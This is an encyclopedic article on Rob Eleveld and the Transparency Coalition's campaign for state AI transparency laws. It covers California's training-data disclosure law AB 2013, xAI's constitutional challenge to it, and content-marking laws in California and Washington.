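# Rob Eleveld and the Transparency Coalition's campaign for state AI transparency laws

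## Rob Eleveld, the Transparency Coalition and the argument for disclosure

Rob Eleveld is an American former software executive. In 2023 he and Jai Jaisimha, an engineer and entrepreneur, founded the Transparency Coalition, a Seattle nonprofit also known as Transparency Coalition.AI or TCAI. The Coalition lobbies US state legislatures for laws on generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video resembling the material it learned from. It wants developers to disclose what kinds of data they trained their models on and where the data came from, and to mark their models' output so that people can recognise it as AI-made. In 2024 California passed AB 2013 with the Coalition's support. It was the first US law requiring training data disclosure.

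### Eleveld's career

Eleveld comes from Grand Rapids, Michigan, and studied engineering at Dartmouth College. According to the Transparency Coalition's *About us*, he then spent five years on active duty as a Navy officer aboard the attack submarine USS Batfish, and later earned an MBA and an engineering master's degree at Stanford. Starting in 2000, when he co-founded the software company Vykor, he was chief executive of four small and mid-sized technology companies. He said in June 2024 on the *Gen AI Series* of From Startup to Exit, a podcast for entrepreneurs, that he had shut down two of them, laying off twenty-odd people each time.

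Eleveld became chief executive of Whitepages in 2016, led the spinoff of its enterprise unit and renamed that unit Ekata in 2019. Ekata sold identity verification and fraud detection to other businesses. Mastercard bought it in 2021 for $850 million, and Eleveld stayed for two years to help with the integration. He often cites Ekata when he talks about AI, because it was a machine learning company that paid for its data.

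### Founding, money and structure

The idea dates from the summer of 2023, when Eleveld raised his worries about generative AI with Jaisimha, a friend of about fifteen years, around a campfire on Whidbey Island. Eleveld had been worrying since about June, the two men told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, in 2024. A week after the campfire, Jaisimha emailed him to say they should talk more. Jaisimha brought the technical background, with a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Washington and experience at Microsoft, Amazon, RealNetworks and several start-ups.

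The Coalition dates from September 2023, though accounts differ because it is two legal entities. The tax return of its lobbying arm, the Transparency Coalition Action Fund, covers a first period beginning on 14 September 2023 and gives that month as the founding date (reproduced in Siviq's *Transparency Coalition Action Fund*). The charity followed in April 2024, according to its own first return, which Siviq also reproduces. Eleveld on the podcast and Gillam (2024), in *A call for AI data transparency*, a University of Washington profile of Jaisimha, both give October 2023, which is presumably when the work began.

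The Transparency Coalition's founders set up a 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation to deal with legislators, then added a 501(c)(3) charity for research, publishing and public education. US tax law gives a 501(c)(4) wide freedom to lobby, but its donors get no tax deduction. Donations to a 501(c)(3) are deductible, in exchange for limits on the charity's lobbying.

Eleveld told GeekWire that he and his wife were providing the initial seed funding. The Action Fund reported $250,000 in contributions for its first three and a half months. As is normal, the public copy of its tax return omits donors' names, so it doesn't show how much of that came from the Elevelds. Jaisimha received $30,000 for the period and Eleveld received nothing. In 2024 the Action Fund took in about $200,000 and spent about $260,000, while the charity raised $435,000 and paid Jaisimha $80,000. Eleveld, the charity's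 president, again drew no salary. Outside funders are hard to trace. Grantable's *Transparency Coalition Ai*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists only one grant, $32,500 in 2025 from the Hug Morenz Foundation for Media Literacy. Jaisimha said on the podcast that the group gets meetings because it takes no corporate funding, but outsiders can't confirm from the returns that it takes none.

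These are small budgets for a group that takes on Google, Meta and OpenAI. Eleveld explained how a small group could matter by describing AI policy as a market. Demand is plentiful, from parents, copyright holders, researchers and unions, but supply is short because most state legislators have one staff member, who is basically a scheduler. In his view, legislators lack a basic education in how AI works and usable wording for bills. He said half the language in one of the California bills the Coalition was then supporting came from Jaisimha.

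In May 2025 the Transparency Coalition (2025), where Eleveld is chief executive, announced four new directors for its two boards. They included the chief executive of Whitepages and a former policy chief of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit critical of social media. The group's principles put citizens first, "starting with kids", and commit it to action, partnerships and a long fight. The group also goes well beyond disclosure in saying that small businesses and copyright holders should decide who uses their data, through opt-in or licensing.

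### What training data is, and why developers stopped describing it

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. A developer gathers text, images or recordings, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts or reproduces the patterns in that material well. The Virginia General Assembly's *Brief* on the subject notes that modern systems need extremely large amounts of training data, and that collecting it is sometimes commercially sensitive.

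On the podcast, Jaisimha said that by mid-2024 commercial models had been trained on web pages of every sort, social media posts, audio from YouTube videos, scanned books and some paywalled newspaper articles. He said most of this became known because researchers found the material or copyright owners proved it was there, not because developers disclosed it. He also objected to the industry's phrase "publicly available", which also covers personal details that a stranger puts on a website without asking you.

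*Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reports that developers are sharing less about their training datasets than they used to, and that people commonly cite the threat of lawsuits as the reason. The EU and Japan allow training on copyrighted work under certain restrictions, but US law is unsettled, so a developer that documents its sources may be giving plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

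Developers also object that their training data is a trade secret. The Transparency Coalition's *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret* answers that the documentation it wants resembles the ingredients label on food. Eleveld's reply is more careful. He said that the valuable secrets are in how a company processes and curates its data, and that companies that have announced licensing deals with sites like Reddit can't maintain that every source is secret. That seems right if developers must disclose only a broad summary, but the argument is weaker if they must disclose the full list, since the choice and proportions of sources are part of the curation.

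He also suspects worse motives. The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI argues for AI openness and accountability at 2024 Nordic Innovation Summit* (2024) reports that he told the summit in Seattle that OpenAI had deleted two book datasets used in training because "They wanted to hide something". The Authors Guild alleged the deletion in a lawsuit, but the motive is Eleveld's inference.

### The case for disclosure

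Eleveld has made his case mainly in interviews, talks and testimony. His contributor page at Tech Policy Press, an online magazine on technology and democracy, contains only a biography.

Eleveld starts from the idea that a model has inputs and outputs like any other system and "isn't just some magic box", as he told GeekWire. He thinks people who understand models at that level will ask better questions about them.

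Eleveld argues that nobody can judge an AI model's outputs without knowing its inputs. He cites Ekata as evidence. When its fraud scores went wrong in Southeast Asia or Europe, it was because the company had less training data for those regions than for the United States, so it worked with customers there to fix the gap. The Transparency Coalition's *Input Safeguards* makes the point more generally with the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". A business buying an AI product has no information about the quality of the data behind it, and a developer can hide its use of private or copyrighted material. Buyers need the information to judge quality, regulators to judge legality, and authors to find out whether the data includes their books. Testifying for AB 2013 in Sacramento, Eleveld said that ["all key stakeholders deserve to understand"](Transparency Coalition) what goes into the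 models.

The comparison with Ekata is limited because a chatbot's errors are harder to trace. A fraud score for Thailand depends heavily on data about Thailand, so that data is the obvious place to look for the cause of an error. A chatbot's answer depends on all of its training data, later tuning and the design of the product, and a list of sources won't show which of these failed. Eleveld doesn't accept the distinction. On the podcast he said that when a chatbot tells a user to commit suicide, the developer has lost control of its training data, "Pure and simple". The fault could also lie in the tuning or the product design, though he has a point that a developer who took in data indiscriminately will struggle to trace a failure to its source.

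Eleveld also argues against waiting to regulate. Eleveld, who has three children, says that legislators did nothing about social media and that the experiment failed; he cited the 41 state attorneys general then suing Meta. He also compares technology with finance, which governments regulate because some people will otherwise commit fraud. The social media comparison supports acting early, but it is a much weaker argument for regulating training data in particular, since the complaints about social media mostly concern how the products work.

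The last step in Eleveld's argument is consent. He wants developers to use personal data and copyrighted work only if the owner has opted in beforehand. At the Nordic summit he said, correctly, that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, covers hospitals and insurers but not a phone's record of a visit to a cancer clinic. He also said that language models were absorbing such records, but offered no evidence. The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI urges adoption of ‘Do Not Train’ data* proposes a milder measure, a label that owners can use to refuse the use of their data. This is closer to an opt-out, because the owner has to act.

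ITIF's *How Rules for Publicly Available Data Are Shaping the Future of AI* (2026) urges policymakers to regulate outputs instead of training inputs, and warns that tight rules on public web data will push AI development to more permissive countries. This is a serious objection to mandatory opt-in, but it has less force against disclosure, which takes no data away from anyone. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) is a stronger challenge to the Coalition's case. It describes gaps in specification, enforcement and outcome, meaning that a law can require the wrong information, go unenforced, or produce accurate disclosures that change nothing. Part of its evidence comes from real nutrition labels, which Eleveld likes to use as a comparison.

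### The Data Declaration

The Coalition published its own disclosure template, the Data Declaration, in *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration*. A developer would fill in sixteen fields for each dataset.

| Subject | Fields | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, owner, description, size, category | Text or a number; the categories are web text, images, music, video and books |
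| Licence | Type and name | Commercial, proprietary, public domain or a fair use claim; names such as Apache or Creative Commons |
| Dates | Periods of collection and use | Start and end dates |
| Personal information | Whether present, whether people opted in, the legal mechanism, whether anonymised before training | Yes or no; mechanisms include terms of service and privacy policies |
| Copyright | Whether present, and on what basis | Yes or no; fair use or commercial licence |
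| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used artificially generated data | Yes or no |

The Coalition compares a Data Declaration to a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses the risks of a software or technology service. Corporate customers often insist on one before they buy. The Coalition hopes that AI buyers will come to expect Data Declarations in the same way, whether or not governments require them. It still wants a legal duty to disclose, arguing that a false declaration would then break the law and that consumers and competitors would have a way to act against companies that make one.

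Unlike with a SOC 2 report, though, the developer, not an auditor, writes a Data Declaration. Until someone independent inspects the data, readers have to rely on the company's own account. Eleveld expects third-party audits, and told the podcast's audience of entrepreneurs that there was a business in providing them. The template is also short on detail. An author who reads "books" and "fair use" learns little about her own book unless she can find out what the named dataset contains.

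### Would licensing make models narrower?

Eleveld told GeekWire in 2024 that when developers must pay for licences, training data becomes part of their "cost of goods", or what a company spends to produce the thing it sells. He argued that this cost would lead developers to choose smaller projects, such as detecting pancreatic cancer, over models meant to answer every question. In one year, Ekata spent $11 million on data licences, roughly a sixth of its revenue of about $67 million and several times its bill for cloud computing. Jaisimha argues on technical grounds that a model for protein chemistry doesn't need to summarise Shakespeare, and that curated data makes errors less likely.

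But the claim assumes that developers must pay for licences, and a disclosure law doesn't require anyone to license anything. The Data Declaration itself accepts a claim of fair use, the US doctrine that permits some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Buick (2025) likewise argues in *Copyright and AI training data* that transparency requirements alone can't resolve the copyright dispute.

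For disclosure to lead to licensing, it would need enough detail for owners to recognise their work. Courts would also have to reject fair use for training, or Congress would have to require licences, because copyright is federal law and a state legislature can't do this by itself. States have more room to require opt-in for personal data. Owners would also need remedies large enough to make a licence cheaper for companies than a later lawsuit. Eleveld suggested that a company that must publish that it uses personal information will think about lawsuits and may take the information out. That's plausible, but only where the lawsuits have a chance of winning.

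Even compulsory licensing might not favour narrow models. If a licence costs a flat fee, a company with hundreds of millions of users spreads it thinly, while a start-up working on one cancer can't. The large developers' early licensing deals sat comfortably alongside general-purpose models. Eleveld sees the danger to start-ups elsewhere. Without licensing rules, he said, a big developer would simply take a promising start-up's data. He has kept to the view that regulation and innovation are compatible, telling the interviewer Clark Westmont in 2025 that ["Competition can happen inside guardrails"]

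, a line that the Transparency Coalition posted on the social network Bluesky.

Since 2024, general-purpose models have instead become the standard product, and many specialised tools are adaptations of them, a route Jaisimha had allowed for in Gillam's profile. In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe developers still fighting for more freedom to gather data so that they can keep scaling up, while copyright holders fight back in courts and legislatures. Eleveld's prediction remains untested because nobody has yet imposed the general licensing duty it assumes. Legislators should not expect a disclosure law to produce narrower models.

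### Present harms and catastrophic risk

The post *Focus on AI’s real harms, not end-of-humanity hype* on the Transparency Coalition's website is a short extract from Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion essay by Alex Hanna, of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. The essay first appeared online on 12 August 2023, according to Scientific American's *Emily M. Bender*, a month before the Coalition existed.

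Hanna and Bender argue that talk of human extinction serves AI companies by drawing regulators' attention away from wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination and wage theft. They also share the Coalition's complaint about undisclosed training data. OpenAI had said that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, and Hanna and Bender objected that no outsider could test this while the company refused even to describe the data.

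Reposting an extract doesn't commit the Coalition to the whole essay, but the Coalition does sympathize with it. Jaisimha said on the podcast that he sometimes collaborates with Bender, and Eleveld mocked the ambition to build a "cyborg deity". They talk mostly about harms that people already report: lost privacy, copied work, deepfakes and, increasingly, chatbots that endanger children.

However, they have not treated catastrophic risk as a rival cause. In 2025 the Coalition's Bluesky account followed New York's RAISE Act, a bill requiring safety protocols for the most powerful models, and a similar bill in Michigan. It publicised the New York sponsors' arguments for their bill, and thanked "allies in AI safety" when the US Senate removed a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

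## California's training data law, AB 2013

AB 2013 requires companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. Jacqui Irwin, a Democratic member of the state Assembly from Thousand Oaks, introduced the bill in January 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block it three days earlier. A federal appeals court heard the case in November 2026.

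### From introduction to signature

Irwin presented the bill as a consumer measure. She said that public confidence in AI hadn't kept pace with the industry's adoption of it, and that people who knew what data a product had been trained on could compare it with competing products. The version that reached the Assembly's privacy committee on 30 April 2024 covered every kind of AI and required a description of each dataset.

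Eleveld testified for the bill at that hearing. According to the Transparency Coalition, he told the committee that the bill's requirements were "not heavy-handed" and wouldn't hold back small businesses, and he warned against repeating the inaction of social media's early years. The Coalition reports that the committee approved the bill 8 to 1.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the hearing, *AB 2013* (2024), lists only four supporters besides the Coalition: the privacy advocates Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice, the Concept Art Association and the Santa Monica Democratic Club. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce led a larger group that would oppose the bill unless Irwin amended it. That group included the trade association TechNet and several organizations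 representing banks and insurers.

The Chamber of Commerce's group wanted the bill to cover only high-risk AI, define "developer" more narrowly, exempt systems already in use and rule out a private right of action. Committee staff mostly disagreed. They saw no reason to exempt products that Californians were already using, though they conceded that a developer might have no record of when it first used an old dataset.

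Industry had more success with its trade secret objection. The Chamber of Commerce argued that the choice of data helps distinguish AI providers from one another. Staff thought any single description was unlikely to reveal much, but that a competitor might combine them to work out exactly what a developer had used. They therefore proposed replacing "a description of each dataset" with a "high-level summary of the datasets". This amendment weakened the bill more than any other, because a description of each dataset, with its source or owner, would have given writers and illustrators a list of places to look for their own work.

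More changes followed in the Senate. By the hearing on 25 June, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), developers could give the number of data points in general ranges, and Irwin had added exemptions for aircraft systems and national defence. The California Labor Federation now supported the bill because employers were using AI to hire and assess workers. Senators later narrowed the bill to generative AI, as *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* recounts. The narrower bill probably didn't address much of the Federation's concern, since software that only scores job applicants doesn't generate anything.

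The legislature passed AB 2013 in late August. The Transparency Coalition (2024) and five other organisations released a letter on 24 September urging Newsom to sign it. The others were the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild, the National Music Publishers Association, the Dataset Providers Alliance and IGGY Ventures. Most of these groups represent people who own material that AI companies want, or who license it to them.

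### How much the Coalition contributed

The Transparency Coalition's *Big win for AI transparency* (2024) quotes Eleveld as saying after the signing that the Coalition had "partnered closely" with Irwin and her team. The public evidence supports a more modest description of its role. Staff of both committees listed the Coalition as a supporter, and Eleveld spoke at an important hearing. But staff also described the bill as "author-sponsored", meaning that Irwin was carrying it on her own initiative and not for an outside group. They quoted several other supporters at length but not the Coalition, and they did not credit it with any of the bill's wording.

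The Coalition may well have helped draft AB 2013, but there is no evidence that the bill would have failed without its help. Eleveld said that Jaisimha had supplied half the language of one California bill, but he could have meant SB 942, a bill on marking AI-made content that the Coalition was also backing. The overlap between AB 2013 and the Data Declaration doesn't prove the Coalition's influence either, because researchers had been proposing similar documentation for years. The amendments also moved AB 2013's text away from the Coalition's template, in which a developer describes each dataset separately.

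### What developers must publish

The law covers generative AI systems, and substantial modifications to them, released since 1 January 2022, whether or not users pay. The developer must post documentation on its website before making the system available to Californians. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity (such as detecting fraud or cyberattacks), systems whose sole purpose is operating aircraft, and systems that a developer builds for national security or defence and offers only to federal bodies.

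The documentation must include a high-level summary covering twelve topics. The law doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level" summary must be or what form it must take. Oakland Privacy had warned in 2024 that, without rules on format, companies might publish documents useful only to engineers. Some developers may also lack the information. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that a company building on scraped data or someone else's model may be unable to establish who licensed what, or whether the data includes personal information.

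OpenAI's disclosure shows how little a company may choose to write. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* quotes or describes passages in which OpenAI lists the broad kinds of data it uses and says that it takes steps to reduce personal information and lets users opt out of training. The table compares only those passages, not the whole disclosure, with the law's twelve topics.

| Topic in AB 2013 | What OpenAI's statements give |
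|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data; data from partners; data from users, human trainers and researchers. No names |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | Nothing |
| Number of data points | Nothing |
| Types of data points | Nothing beyond the kinds of source |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Nothing |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Some data comes through partners; no terms |
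| Personal information | OpenAI tries to reduce it, which implies that some is present |
| Aggregate consumer information | Nothing |
| Cleaning and processing | The reduction of personal information |
| Period of collection | Nothing |
| Dates of first use | Nothing |
| Synthetic data | OpenAI uses it |

A novelist who reads these statements learns that OpenAI trains on public material, which she had probably assumed. She can't tell whether "public" includes pirated books, which publishers are partners, or whether her own novel is in the data. The statements are more useful to a ChatGPT user, who learns that his conversations may become training data unless he opts out.

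Google's statement is also brief but somewhat more candid. Google says that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which it uses under licence or "pursuant to law", and that some contain personal information. Anthropic published the most detailed document of the three and tried to address every topic. But *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, a Model Republic newsletter post by a writer fairly sympathetic to the industry on copyright, concludes that the document plainly misses the spirit of the law. The writer also faults AB 2013 for demanding precision about unimportant things such as dates.

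A company that discloses too little faces limited legal risk. AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and sets no penalty. Assembly staff expected enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute under which the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties can also sue under that law, but only if they lost money because of the violation, and they can win only restitution or a court order. An author who objects to a company training on her book would therefore have to show that she lost money because the company didn't disclose that it had used the book.

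### xAI v. Bonta

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and said that its datasets were valuable "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a partial disclosure of its own. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued.

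The company makes three constitutional claims:

- **Takings.** The Fifth Amendment forbids government to take private property without compensation. xAI says that its training data and methods are trade secrets, and that forced publication destroys their value.
- **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment restricts government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI says that California is forcing it to make statements it would rather not make.
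- **Vagueness.** Under the Fourteenth Amendment a law must be clear enough for people to know what it requires. Chamber of Progress had made a similar complaint in 2024 about the phrase "but not be limited to" in the list of disclosures.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on 5 March 2026. He first rejected California's argument that xAI had no standing, or legal right to sue. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, the threat of enforcement was credible because xAI had complied only in part and clearly wanted to disclose no more, while the state had declined to rule enforcement out.

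But he found that xAI was unlikely to succeed on any of the three claims. He accepted that training data could in principle qualify as a trade secret, but he objected to xAI's evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him calling it "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, he said xAI hadn't shown its datasets or processing methods to be more sensitive than its competitors'. He also accepted the state's argument that the disclosures could help consumers evaluate AI systems.

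California's victory is narrow. Bernal decided only that xAI hadn't proved it had secrets, and left open whether a developer could. xAI could return with specific evidence, which courts often let companies file under seal. Its takings claim would still have to overcome the April 2024 amendment, because it's hard to see how a company gives away a valuable secret by writing three paragraphs as general as OpenAI's.

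xAI appealed in March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the case is No. 26-1591. Its argument there, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), is that California had offered only "consumer curiosity" as a reason for the law, that Bernal himself recognised this wasn't enough, and that he then speculated that the state might find a better reason later. California answers that transparency for the public is an important governmental interest.

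The outcome depends largely on how strictly the court reviews the law. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court set a lenient test for laws that require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what they sell. Such a law generally survives if it is reasonably related to a substantial public interest and doesn't unduly burden speech. xAI argues that the test applies only to misleading advertising, and that the required disclosures aren't commercial speech because they don't propose a sale.

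The Transparency Coalition signed Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed on 22 July in support of California. Eighteen organisations and a group of individuals joined the brief, including the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They reply that the Ninth Circuit has already applied *Zauderer* beyond misleading advertising, in a 2019 case about the city of Berkeley's cell phone warnings. They also say that governments require food labels because manufacturers have no commercial reason to mention saturated fat, and note that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients at a hearing in February, while arguing that the data was a trade secret.

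xAI's best precedent is probably *X Corp. v. Bonta*. In that 2024 case the Ninth Circuit ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated politically contentious kinds of content. xAI points out that AB 2013 similarly requires developers to explain the "intended purpose" of their datasets and data cleaning. The brief's answer is that the social media law forced companies to reveal opinions on disputed political subjects, whereas nobody disputes why a developer cleans data. That holds for removing duplicates. It holds less well for a company that filters its data for political slant, and xAI might say that this describes its own work on Grok.

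The Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The appeal concerns only the preliminary injunction, so the lawsuit will continue even if California wins. The court's reasoning could matter more than the result. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) warns that a free speech win for xAI would give companies a model for attacking other transparency laws, including New York's RAISE Act and SB 53, California's law on the most powerful models. Whitmer and Rashkovich work for the group that filed the brief, but their concern is reasonable because those laws also compel companies to publish information about their products.

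### Whether the disclosures achieve anything

Some of AB 2013's sharpest critics want more transparency. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes three gaps, the first of which is between the law's aims and the information it requires. Developers must describe their data, but they don't have to give anyone access to it. An illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on her drawings needs a way to submit a drawing and get a yes or no, which neither California nor the EU requires. Someone checking whether a dataset represents the population fairly needs a large random sample or the whole dataset.

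Even full access to a model's training data would leave some questions unanswered. A balanced dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model, and a developer can compensate for a skewed one by giving underrepresented groups more weight during training. A search for exact matches will miss a paraphrase or translation of an author's work. The California Chamber of Commerce said in 2024 that a buyer can't tell from a model's training data whether the model will work for a particular task.

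The second gap is enforcement. Since the penalties are fairly small and a full description could help plaintiffs, a developer may rationally choose to say too little. Outsiders cannot easily detect omissions, because a model can learn from a document without reproducing it. Eleveld compares AB 2013 to nutrition labels, which have had enforcement problems of their own. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration sampled foods and found that 48% had labels that misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

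The EU has a standard template for training data summaries and can fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, yet its early results are poor too. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports vague and incomplete summaries, and a preliminary count found no summaries for 46 models. Blankvoort and colleagues' complaint that developers are skirting a mandate is based on this research and concerns the EU's rules, not California's. The research suggests that a standard template and large potential fines are not enough, although the EU's power to impose those fines began only in August 2026.

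The third gap, between accurate disclosure and real change, arises because people rarely read such documents or act on them. It's too early to test this in California, where the law has been in force for less than a year. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* mostly proposes better enforcement: a named agency with enough money and staff, and penalties in proportion to the violation.

Defenders of the law reply that a summary is a minimum on which legislators can build. Whitmer and Rashkovich argue that businesses as well as consumers need the information, since a financial adviser who knows nothing about an AI tool's data may be failing in his duties to clients. The Center for AI and Digital Policy makes a safety argument in its guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. It says that removing certain data from training is probably the best safeguard against people using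 AI to make biological or chemical weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a developer has done this unless the developer discloses something about its data. AB 2013 requires developers to describe their data cleaning, so a good summary could help, though readers would still have to trust the developer's description.

Whitmer and Rashkovich's most concrete example is LAION-5B, a public collection of images scraped from the web that developers used to train image generators. In 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries in the dataset as suspected child sexual abuse material. The researchers could do this because they had access to the dataset itself, which AB 2013 doesn't give anyone. But once they had published their findings, buyers could have learned which models were trained on LAION-5B from disclosures that named it, though not from disclosures that listed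 only "publicly available data."

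## Marking AI-made content and disclosing training data in Washington State

Eleveld links the disclosure of training data to the marking of AI-made content. Ahead of the 2025 legislative sessions, he told Pluribus News that people needed to trust what goes into AI models and also "what's real and what's not real". California had already passed a law on each subject, and the Transparency Coalition sought similar laws in Washington, its home state. Washington passed a content-marking law weaker than California's, but two attempts to pass a training data law failed.

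### The California model, SB 942

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator from Menlo Park, wrote SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, which Newsom signed on 19 September 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024) defines a covered provider as anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users.

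Such a company had to put a latent disclosure, or hidden mark, in the images, video and audio its system created. As far as was technically feasible and reasonable, the mark had to give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. The company also had to offer users a visible label and provide a free tool that let anyone upload a file or paste a link to check whether the company's AI had made or altered the content. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for it.

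The detection tool checks only for content made by the company that provides it. Oakland Privacy had warned that general AI detectors are unreliable, and that one had flagged parts of the US Constitution as likely AI-written. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024) that a company can detect its own marks more easily, and that an online service could also keep a record of everything it produces and compare uploads with that. A negative result means only that one company's tool found nothing, so a video could still have come from another company's AI.

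At the committee's hearing on 18 June 2024, the only registered supporters were the Coalition and PERK Advocacy, a children's education group. TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations opposed the bill and said they would prefer a federal standard. By 24 August, after amendments and a delay to the start date, TechNet (2024) wrote to Becker that all four were now neutral. The June version required the hidden mark to show which parts of a file AI had altered, but the final text did not. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) records final votes of 73 to 0 in the Assembly and 35 to 2 in the Senate.

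Jaisimha testified for SB 942, saying that its requirements wouldn't inhibit small businesses and that the "technology behind it is proven", according to the Transparency Coalition's *Gov. Newsom signs California AI Transparency Act into law* (2024). The Coalition backed the bill when few others did. Its part in the drafting is harder to establish, since committee staff again described the bill as author-sponsored. However, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from the Office of Senator Josh Becker, quotes Jaisimha as saying that the Coalition was proud to support legislators "in crafting and passing" the law. This remark carries more weight than the Coalition's announcements because the senator's own office published it.

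### California delays and rewrites the law

SB 942 was supposed to take effect on 1 January 2026. In October 2025 Newsom signed AB 853, which moved the date to 2 August 2026, as Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) explains. (Becker's office gives 1 August, but the statute says 2 August.)

AB 853 also extended the law beyond AI companies. From 1 January 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data in the files people post and show it to users, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). Makers of cameras, phones and other recording devices get duties in 2028. These additions matter because SB 942 covered only the first of three steps Assembly staff had described for marking content: labeling what is fake, labeling what is real, and making platforms display the labels.

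The original duties lasted less than two months. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1000, Becker's rewrite, which took effect immediately. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), removes the million-user threshold, so the law now covers anyone whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in California. It drops the visible label. The detection tool becomes a "disclosure verification tool", and a company may send users to someone else's tool instead of building one. The hidden mark must follow widely recognised industry standards and show whether the AI created or altered the file, though cropping, resizing and other minor edits don't count as alterations.

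Becker's reasons, given in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), were that some marking methods couldn't yet withstand file compression or deliberate attack, and that visible labels lead people to assume that anything unlabelled is authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which would support the bill only if Becker amended it, objected that a visible label is the easiest way for a consumer to learn where a picture came from. This objection is strongest until platforms must start displaying hidden data, because before then a viewer has to suspect a file and find the right tool to check it.

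Disability Rights California pointed out that someone with ALS may speak through an AI-generated voice, and that marking the recording would label their own words as synthetic and might reveal their disability. SB 1000 exempts assistive technology until 2029 and sets a $50,000 penalty for companies that falsely claim the exemption.

The Coalition supported SB 1000. It wrote in its letter that the technology for marking content "is still in development", a more cautious assessment than Jaisimha's in 2024. Supporters had also defended the original law by saying it applied only to the largest companies. They can no longer make that argument in California, although letting small developers use another company's tool should reduce their costs.

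Assembly staff identified two basic weaknesses in watermarks, in 2024 and again in 2026. A screenshot, file compression or an image editor can remove one fairly easily. Someone can also fake one by running a real photograph through an AI system that returns it unchanged except for the mark, which lets a politician discredit a genuine picture. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures that Newsom signed with SB 1000. The ban may restrain companies, but it is unlikely to deter scammers who are already committing fraud.

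### HB 1170 becomes law in Washington

Clyde Shavers, a Democratic state representative from Island County, introduced a Washington version of each California law in January 2025. The Transparency Coalition worked closely with Shavers and the committee chair, Cindy Ryu, to shape the bills, according to its *Two AI transparency bills get first hearing in Washington legislature* (2025). HB 1170, the content-marking bill, closely followed SB 942.

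Jaisimha testified for the bill on 17 January 2025, as did Tom Kemp, a technology policy writer who had worked on the California bill. According to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1170* (2025), opponents argued that the bill required technology that didn't exist, because nobody had a foolproof way to make a watermark permanent, and that it would turn AI companies into "the AI police". The committee approved the bill 8 to 5, but it never left the House.

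In July the state's AI Task Force discussed the bill. The legislature had created the task force in 2024 as an advisory body under the attorney general's office, with some members from industry. Ryan Harkins of Microsoft suggested three changes, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Washington State AI Task Force works on getting transparency and disclosure right* (2025). He wanted the bill to use the term "provenance detection tools", since software that guesses whether something is AI-made is often wrong. He also wanted it to require marks that are difficult to remove or recoverable, instead of permanent. Finally, he wanted creators to be able to attach their names, so that a reader could see, for example, that a picture came from the New York Times. The House's 2026 version included all three changes.

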